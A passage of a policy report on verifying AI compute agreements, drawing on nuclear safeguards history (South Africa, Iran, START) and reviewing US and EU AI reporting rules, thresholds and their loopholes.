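In March 1993, while this work was under way, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The first declaration had not mentioned the weapons, but it was not false, because it had to list the material that existed when the agreement took effect, and it already included the uranium from the weapons. Inspectors returned with weapons specialists, compared the uranium issued to the weapons program with the amount that came back,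 visited the former workshops and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. The government had destroyed most of the weapon design documents, but enough material records survived for the IAEA to report later that year that it found no sign of anything left over.

This was a judgment about consistency, and some uncertainty remained in the material balance. The logs were persuasive partly because operators had written them to run the plant, years before there was a declaration to defend. A forger would also have had to make them match the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which inspectors could still measure. South Africa had decided to give up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so the case is weak evidence of how inspectors would fare with an owner who had something to hide.

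De Klerk's speech also shows that a list of present holdings can be accurate and still leave out the most important part of the history. A first AI declaration should therefore cover what an owner has trained as well as which models it still has. South Africa faced no penalty for its past program, which made disclosure much easier. If an AI agreement punished training runs that were legal at the time, owners would have a strong reason not to declare them.

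### What a past training run leaves behind

Past runs matter because a later run can start from an old checkpoint. If a company omitted a model trained with 10^26 FLOP from its first declaration, it could later declare a run of only 10^25 FLOP that secretly built on that model.

The closest equivalent to the separated plutonium is the checkpoint, but it is poor physical evidence. Americium in plutonium can reveal the plutonium's age, and a file contains nothing comparable. A copy is also identical to the original. A company can eliminate the checkpoint completely by destroying every drive that holds a copy, whereas North Korea could not be sure of cleaning every surface around its glove boxes. The chips are no better as evidence, since they may show some wear after years of use, but the wear doesn't identify the job that caused it.

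Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records, as they did in South Africa, and the best ones would come from outside the company. Chip suppliers know what they delivered and when. The grid company knows how much electricity the site used. A 29-day run at the example site with 100,000 H100s would take about 124 gigawatt-hours. Usage that high could contradict a claim that the chips were switched off for the month, but not a claim that they were running inference. Inspectors could learn more from the AI company's own training logs if they could test them against the finished model.

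Inspectors could also attempt a balance for computation:

*computation the chips could have done = declared training + inference + other work + unused capacity*

Over three years at 40% utilization, the example site could do about 3.8×10^27 FLOP. Even if good records accounted for 95% of this, the remaining 1.9×10^26 FLOP would be enough for almost two training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An owner can attribute almost any gap to unused capacity, which nobody can measure afterward. Measurement errors caused a similar problem in the uranium balance, but inspectors could measure the tails again.

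The first declaration is therefore likely to be the weakest part of an AI regime. States could improve it by requiring companies to preserve their logs, meter data and checkpoints as soon as negotiations become serious. When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, it showed how quickly an operator can destroy unsecured evidence.

### Iran: late notice with a legal defense

Iran's best-known dispute with the IAEA began over when it had to declare a plant. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that an enrichment plant was under construction at Natanz. Iran argued that it did not have to report the plant yet, because the deadline under the original Code 3.1 had not passed. In February 2003 it accepted the modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to declare a plant once it decides to build it. In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that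 it was suspending the modified version and returning to the original.

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of having hidden the site, which was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors who visited in late October found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but none had been installed yet. The plant matched the design information Iran had just supplied.

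Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the 2003 change, so the old rule still applied. Fordow was due to start operating in 2011, and by that rule the notice was more than a year early. The IAEA replied that Iran's safeguards agreement allowed changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only if both sides agreed, and contained no procedure for suspending them. However, in March 2009, before the Fordow disclosure, the IAEA's own legal adviser had told the Board that although Iran's return to the old rule was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself.

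The date of the decision to build was therefore crucial, because if Iran had chosen Fordow for enrichment before March 2007, it had broken the modified rule even on its own reading of the law. Iran said that Fordow had been one of several emergency sites prepared in case of attack, and that its nuclear agency received it in the second half of 2007, a few months after the suspension. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but these couldn't establish when Iran decided to put centrifuges in the tunnels.

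Data centers would make this defense easier. A cloud company could build a hall for ordinary servers, leave it empty for a year and then assign it to AI training. Its lawyers could plausibly argue that the company decided to use the hall for AI only when it made the assignment. An agreement would do better to require notice after events that leave evidence outside the company, such as a grid connection above a certain size or an order for a certain number of chips. It should also state whether the duty to give notice needs domestic ratification, and bar any party from suspending that duty alone.

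Iran resumed applying the modified rule under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, describes Iran as the only state not applying the rule among those with such an agreement and significant nuclear activities. The IAEA has therefore received no early design information for new reactors Iran has publicly announced.

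On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material. The investigation began after inspectors detected uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Also on 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and both countries struck Iran again from 28 February 2026.

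Bushehr, a nuclear power plant, was the only site the IAEA inspected in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, as Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports. Elsewhere the agency relies mostly on satellite images and on figures from before the war:

| Subject | What the IAEA knows | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kg | How much exists now, and where |
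| Isfahan tunnel complex | Uranium enriched up to 20% and 60% was in storage there; images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance | What is inside now |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran declared it and says that it came under attack | Its exact location, design and condition, or whether it contains nuclear material |
| Other bombed enrichment plants | Their locations, their earlier designs and the damage visible from above | The condition of the equipment and material inside |
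| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops that make them since February 2021 | How many Iran has, or whether it is making more |

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November, its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the interruption would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. It offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the Iranian nuclear agency's headquarters in Tehran, but by November 2026 inspectors still hadn't seen the drawings. Danger at a bombed site is a good reason to delay a visit, but it doesn't explain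 why inspectors can't look at drawings in an office.

The IAEA Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western powers. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that they joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis.

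This history counts against the idea that declaring a project can protect it from attack. Iran had declared Natanz and Fordow, and inspectors visited both regularly until the bombing started. The attackers were worried about what Iran might do with its uranium and what it had not declared, and inspections of the known plants did not resolve either worry. A rival worried about a declared AI project could reason the same way.

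The strikes also ended most of the inspections that the outside world had relied on to know where the uranium was. After an attack on a data center, a rival would probably know even less, because the owner could move the surviving chips and might already have copied the model's checkpoint to drives in another city.

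## What rivals reveal when they exchange site data: the START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other when they agreed to exchange lists of the bases that held them. They did so in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, which limited long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. The United States and Russia signed a successor, New START, in April 2010, which lowered the limits and kept the exchange of site data in a simpler form.

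### What the lists contained

The START I database was part of a Memorandum of Understanding, and the two governments exchanged the data before they signed the treaty. It gave the numbers, types and locations of missile launchers, heavy bombers, missiles, support equipment and related facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. It also gave the missiles' dimensions, precisely enough for an inspector to tell one type from another by measuring them.

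The coordinates went into a separate agreement, which both governments kept from the public. According to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, the United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites, but the Soviet Union wanted to hide the coordinates of its sensitive facilities from the public. The Soviet Union therefore shared these coordinates with the country most likely to attack the facilities while keeping them from almost everyone else.

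Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*, most coordinates were precise only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, so rounding could shift a silo's listed position by more than 900 meters. These coordinates were precise enough to find a base but not to target a silo hardened against nuclear blast.

Each side also drew a site diagram for every facility open to inspection. The diagram was to scale and showed the boundary, the road and rail entrances and the main roads. It included every structure used for declared weapons or their support equipment, and any other structure that was intended for them, large enough to hold them and had an entrance they could fit through. The owner could therefore leave out offices and barracks. For an underground structure, the owner marked the entrances and outlined the space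 below.

Mobile launchers needed different treatment because they survive an attack by moving. Each side provided diagrams of the small areas where it based road-mobile launchers, but gave only the outer boundary of the much larger areas where they could disperse. The other side knew how many launchers there were and where they normally stayed, but not where to find one in a crisis.

Under both treaties, the parties exchanged diagrams early. They exchanged the first START I diagrams on 30 August 1991, a month after the signing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security* reports that they exchanged lists of facilities and diagrams under New START in May 2010. That was nine months before the treaty took effect and about eleven months before either side had the right to inspect.

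### Notices, identifiers and inspections

Lists of weapons soon go out of date, so the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required each side to report a change within five days, giving the number and type of items, their location and the date. Each side also updated the whole database every six months. New START kept the six-monthly updates and the notices of individual changes.

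Some missiles also carried a unique identifier, a production number that the owner applied using its own technology. START I required identifiers only on intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START extended them to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Inspectors could read a missile's number at a base and check whether the database placed that missile there. A number missing from the database would point to an undeclared missile.

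New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Ten were short-notice inspections at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight mainly covered non-deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts had to state how many warheads each missile carried before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose for a count. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten such inspections, each of a randomly chosen missile, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

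Inspectors also compared the base with its diagram. Under START I, an escort gave them an updated copy before the inspection began. A state that wanted to redraw the boundary to exclude a building had to explain what would happen to the building. Both sides then had to agree on the new boundary and on inspections of the area outside it. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because a data center owner could otherwise keep inspectors out of a hall by leasing it to another company.

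### When the exchange stopped

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notices. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Wikipedia's *New START*, and the legal duty to exchange data and admit inspectors ended with it.

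Each government still has the other's old coordinates and diagrams, and the silos have not moved. A list of AI sites would also remain useful after its agreement ended. The chip counts would lose their value within a few years as owners replaced equipment, but the buildings would still be at the listed locations. A government deciding whether to declare its data centers therefore has to consider how a rival might use the list after relations break down.

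### Why access that reassures can also help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this danger prevents many arms agreements. An inspection that shows a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base, or reveal weaknesses elsewhere in the country's forces. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that monitors it. Under an agreement, the monitoring state rewards the other for its restraint and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. Leaving out the lower value that states place on future benefits, the condition for restraint is:

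*[p + d × (1 − p)] × reward ≥ p × gain − cost*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect a program that has not yet succeeded. The gain is how much better off the cheat would be after success than after punishment, and the cost is the cost of trying. The model assumes that a successful program becomes known at once, so the cheat loses the reward after succeeding as well as after being detected.

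Suppose that *p* is 10%, the reward is worth 10, the gain 50 and the cost 1. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9*d*, so the monitors need at least a 33% chance of detection. If the gain were 100, they would need at least 89%.

More access raises the chance of detection, but it also teaches the monitoring state more about its rival. Beyond some level of access, that state would do better to attack with what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If that level gave a 60% chance of detection, an agreement could work in the first case with any access that gave a chance between 33% and 60%. In the second case, no level of access would satisfy both sides.

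In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, the owner could safely allow whatever access the other side needed. Some agreement would therefore always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several cases. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the security office that hid weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing visits to that office and to his palaces even after it had suspended the weapons programs. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where verifying limits would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

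In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections that limited what each side revealed. American negotiators had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but Washington concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. It later proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years.

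These cases are good evidence that fear of spying can block an agreement, but they don't show how often it is the real reason. A government can also cite spying when it dislikes inspections for other reasons. In Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders came to believe that their military had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

START I fits the theory fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union had already found each other's silos by satellite, so the lists they exchanged added little of use to an attacker. Both countries also had missile submarines at sea, which could retaliate even if an attack destroyed every declared base. Data centers, by contrast, lack hardened walls and cannot disperse. A company can keep copies of its models elsewhere but would need years to replace a large site.

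### What an AI declaration would give away

The largest AI sites are hard to hide, and the United Nations brief on verification treats the detectability of large-scale AI development as a reason to monitor computing hardware. Satellites can find such a site, so an attacker would learn little from its address, although the address of a smaller site may be secret. A large site's design information is more sensitive than its address because it could show which hall contains the main training cluster and which substation supplies it.

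Convincing a rival that a site is harmless would not protect the site if the rival only wanted to cause economic damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to impose costs.

Other entries would be valuable even to a rival that never planned an attack. Cluster designs could show a competitor how to connect thousands of chips efficiently, run plans could reveal when a company expected its next model, and dataset entries could expose the sources of its data. If the same cluster also did military or intelligence work, a record of its use might reveal state secrets.

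*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such mixtures of civilian and military use affect arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarizes their comparison: missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI computing falls between the two, since a large cluster is easy to see but has many uses.

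### Declaring training runs for warning, without a cap

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a narrower agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. These runs would be legal only if the owner declared them and accepted monitoring. The agreement would not limit the size of a run or the capabilities of the model.

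National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A technical body under joint control would compare specified records with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for limited access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. The two states would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

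Exchanging site data makes surprises less likely. A state that suddenly discovers a huge foreign training run may rush into an expensive emergency program of its own, but with notice it could respond more calmly. Daley thinks both sides might want this exchange if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leader would have little reason to warn the other side.

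This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's result that an agreement is always possible if monitoring is safe, because their monitoring state offers a better political settlement in return for the other's restraint. Daley's states exchange only warnings, and the leader may gain little from a warning about a project far behind its own. An added benefit, such as access to markets, might persuade the leader, but only if its lead were worth less than what the other side could offer.

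More surprisingly, Daley claims that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose a company regularly reports only its total chip use. A rival with good AI tools could combine these figures with power data, hiring and publications to infer when the company runs its main experiments. It could also store the reports and learn more from them later with better tools. If the company then restricts its reports, the rival doubts its compliance more and asks for further access, which makes the company still more afraid of spying.

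The idea is plausible, but Daley has no case in which the whole cycle has occurred with AI. The INF sensor is evidence against it, since the sensor reduced the need for access to secrets. The effect of a new technology depends on what it does. Better satellites let a state learn more without the other's cooperation, and Coe and Vaynman expect them to make agreements easier. Better analysis of the data an owner supplies makes cooperation riskier for that owner.

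Technical improvements also don't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley expects similar disputes over how large an undeclared training run a regime must be able to catch, and expects opponents to treat every conceivable way to cheat as proof that the agreement can't work.

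He proposes designing monitoring so that the owner can verify what information the monitors collect, keep and pass on. He calls this filterability and acknowledges that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design with taps on network connections inside the data center and separate subsystems to control what information leaves the auditing environment.

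### Ways to declare less

The simplest protection is to limit what the declaration contains. START I did this with rounded coordinates and diagrams that left out irrelevant buildings. An AI owner could similarly declare the capacity of each cluster without disclosing its full network plan. Inspectors would then have more trouble detecting changes to the network, so they might still need to see the plan on the owner's premises.

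States could also disclose information in stages. START I delayed some disclosures to the public, and the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists notices that the parties could release after three months. In an AI agreement, companies could declare sites and total chip numbers first, then cluster designs once both sides had completed some inspections. They could hold back detailed training records until a model was on sale and its methods were less valuable. A rival that wanted early warning would still need to know the size and start date of a training run in advance.

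Keeping the declaration confidential helps against terrorists and commercial competitors, but not against a rival state that receives it. An independent body could read the details and report only whether a site complied. Both sides would have to trust that body, and the CIA's penetration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. Two rivals would probably also rather send their own people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

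Cryptography lets an owner make a declaration without immediately revealing it. The owner writes an entry for each site, adds a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string. The rival receives only the strings. It can't feasibly recover an entry from its string, and the owner can't change an entry later without producing a different string. The random number prevents the rival from hashing every plausible address and chip count to find a match.

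If the rival later sees a suspicious building in a satellite image, it can challenge the owner, who then reveals the entry and random number for that building. If these reproduce one of the original strings, the owner had declared the site before the challenge. If the owner has no matching entry, the site was undeclared. The rival learns nothing about the locations of the other sites.

The agreement would have to allow only one string per site, because an owner with spare strings could prepare several entries for the same building, each with a different chip count, and reveal whichever one suited the inspectors. A matching string also proves only that the owner wrote the entry earlier, so inspectors would still have to check that it was true. A list of unopened strings would do little to reassure a rival worried about an attack or a sudden breakthrough, so the owner would have to open at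 least some of them before a crisis.

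## What US and EU reporting rules have asked for

Two rival governments exchanged the START lists, but under the AI reporting rules the United States and the European Union have written so far, companies report to regulators, and a rival state has no right to see those reports. The rules do show what officials thought an AI company could reasonably report, and where their wording left gaps. The American proposal went further on clusters but never took effect. The European rules cover models in more detail, and most of them are in force.

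### The American proposal of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most capable AI models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

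A company would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster if network links of more than 300 gigabits a second connected the machines, directly or through one another, and the cluster's theoretical maximum for AI training was above 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity. Fine-tuning counted as training, so a company couldn't leave it out. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the training threshold was 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey.

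A company would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any such activity it planned in the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

BIS committed itself to asking about four topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from interference
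- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks

This list left out cluster location and total computing power, although Biden's order had required both. The draft allowed BIS to ask about other matters, so it could have requested them, but it didn't have to.

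BIS thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, close to the 360 hours American operators need to complete the nuclear questionnaire for a reprocessing plant.

The draft didn't specify a number format, and whether the example site had to report depended on which one was used. In 16-bit, its 100,000 H100s peak at 9.9×10^19 operations a second, about 1% below the cluster threshold, so the owner could have installed another 1,100 chips before having to report. In 8-bit, the same chips reach 2×10^20 operations a second, and any cluster of more than about 50,600 H100s would have qualified. Some developers already train partly in 8-bit.

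The network condition created another gap. An owner with two halls of 80,000 H100s each, and no fast link between them, would have had two clusters below the 16-bit threshold. The owner could have connected the halls later and would then have had to report the combined cluster, but officials who did not know about either hall would have had no reason to check whether they had been connected.

Run sizes were also easy to adjust. BIS applied its reporting threshold to each run separately and had no rule for adding up runs that built on one another. At 40% utilization, the example site could complete three such runs of 9×10^25 operations each in a total of 79 days without triggering a report.

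The schedule suited long projects better than short ones. If a company had filed its April notice and decided the next day to start a 29-day run, the run would have ended in mid-May, two months before the next notice told BIS about it. START I, by contrast, gave each side five days to report most changes.

### Objections, checks and the end of the proposal

Industry groups objected that quarterly reports were too frequent and that the fourth topic could cover almost anything. Collecting every leading developer's plans in one place also created an obvious target for spies. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

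Critics also raised a more fundamental legal objection. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure industry can supply the military, and critics argued that Congress had never meant it as a basis for permanent oversight of AI companies. BIS had already argued that military suppliers would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure.

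The same law authorizes the government to inspect a company's records, premises and property and to take sworn testimony. BIS could therefore have checked a report against the building it described, but the proposal set no schedule or method for inspections. The maximum fine under the act is $10,000, which is trivial for the owner of a site whose chips cost billions of dollars, although a willful violation can also lead to a year in prison.

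BIS had even fewer ways to check whether companies had reported everything. A company that had reported an activity would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, but a company that had never reported anything would not have had to confirm this. An owner who had hidden a cluster from the start could therefore have kept it hidden without making a false statement.

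President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the news site PPC Land. The rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. BIS never issued a final version, so the 2024 survey was the only part of this system that companies had to answer.

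### The file for overseas data centers

American officials have asked for something closer to design information from data centers abroad. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries. Under the validated end user program, the United States vets a foreign buyer once and then lets it receive listed goods without a license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers that October.

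According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an operator may have to give detailed information about its customers, technology security and compliance procedures, and the host country has to assure the US government that the technology will be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chairs the committee that decides on applications, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are also members. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, the official list of required information, lets BIS ask for more during its review. Applicants also have to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

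This covers something the 2024 proposal largely left out. A cloud operator's list of customers shows who could be using the chips, and a visiting official can compare the file with the site. The file still contains little information about particular training runs. For example, a customer approved in January could start a large run in June without any change to the list.

The program also gives the owner a reason to cooperate. An operator that refuses to answer doesn't get the easier route to American chips, and one that misbehaves can lose it. This leverage is weaker once the chips have arrived, and it doesn't work on an operator that can buy from a Chinese supplier instead. It would not apply to the example site if the site were in the United States.

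In January 2025 BIS divided the program into "universal" and "national" versions. Applicants for the national version must be data center operators that own their advanced computing capacity, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a US government notice. That May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the January rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. But copies of the regulations still contained the text more than a year later, so an operator reading them could easily overestimate what BIS was enforcing. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, from June 2026, includes the information requirements, and its *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, from August, includes security guidelines for both versions.

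### Voluntary promises and three bills

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. Leading AI companies accepted a framework in August, but the government decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of models covered are also secret. A foreign government therefore can't use the framework to work out which projects Washington has reviewed.

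On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to test that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Reports go to the committee. The terms do not require the companies to tell the government or the public about a cluster or a planned training run.

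The accord had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord's provision for outside auditors is the most relevant to declarations. An auditor with access to a company's training records could confirm a declared run if asked to, but under the accord the auditor's job is to assess whether the company's own controls work.

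*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main control | Who tests the model | What it could reveal about clusters or runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Audits and model documents might describe training |
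| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations | An application might describe training, but only once a model is nearly ready |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Limits on inputs to development would need reports on those inputs |

The last column is inferred, because Hashim and colleagues describe duties that apply to models and mention no general register of clusters or training runs. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have required model cards (short descriptions of a model), risk plans, audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Such documents can include the size of a training run, but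 they usually appear after the run ends.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing a declaration. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and then a discussion draft. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". If the center required a limit on computation, the easiest input to count, a company would have to report its chips and running time to show compliance, and the evaluators working inside the company would be well placed to check the report. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

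### What Europe requires about a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the European market. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began on 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

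The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning possible harm on a large scale, so its provider has to notify the Commission. The notice is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large training run begins. At 40% utilization, the example site passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so its owner would have little reason to wait until then to notify. If the owner decided on a 10^26 FLOP run on 1 March and started it on 1 April, the notice would be due by 15 March.

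The European total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning, the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and the provider's later work on the same model. A provider therefore can't avoid notification by splitting a run into smaller ones, as it could have under the American proposal.

The guidelines accept two ways to estimate computation. One is the chip-based formula used for the example site. The other starts from the model itself:

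*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) would take about 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the calculation counts only those. A regulator with both estimates can compare them, and a mismatch would be a good reason to ask for the training logs.

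The guidelines tolerate an overall error of 30%, which is reasonable for a company that is honestly unsure how to count failed experiments or synthetic data. But for a large provider that reports 10^26 FLOP, 30% is 3×10^25 FLOP. That is three times the amount that triggers notification, so the permitted error could equal the compute of another model that requires notification.

#### The Model Documentation Form

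Providers must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Model Documentation Form, the standard format for this documentation, is part of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither committed to the form. The act's documentation duty still applies to both.

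The form covers the model's architecture, size, inputs and outputs, release dates and license. The provider also describes the training process and the data, including its source and quantity and how staff selected and cleaned it. If the model is a modified version of an earlier one, the provider names the earlier model. This gives a basic model lineage, but not a record of every checkpoint in between.

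The entries on computing are the most useful for checking a cluster. The provider reports the total FLOP, the energy used, and the training time in both calendar days and hardware-days (chips multiplied by days). For a 29-day run at the example site, the provider would report 29 days and 2.9 million H100-days. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the size of the cluster, 100,000 chips, even though the form has no separate entry for it.

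Rounding makes this much less exact. If the provider rounds each entry to one significant figure, as the form permits, it would write 30 days and 3 million H100-days. The true values could be from 25 to 35 days and from 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-days, so the cluster could have between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips. A provider that rents its chips may also be unable to give the energy figure, because the cloud operator has the meter.

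The AI Office can ask for more information, test a model through its interface or source code, and appoint outside experts to help. These powers concern the model, and the act's rules for general-purpose models contain nothing like design information verification. Officials who doubted the reported hardware-days would have to ask for more records instead of counting racks.

#### The public summary of training data

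Every provider of a general-purpose model also has to publish a summary of its training content, using a template the Commission adopted in July 2025. The provider lists the main public datasets it used and states whether it used licensed data, user data or synthetic data. It names the top 10% of the internet domains it collected material from, ranked by amount of content. It also names any models on the market that it used to generate synthetic data, which can reveal a connection between models that share no parameters.

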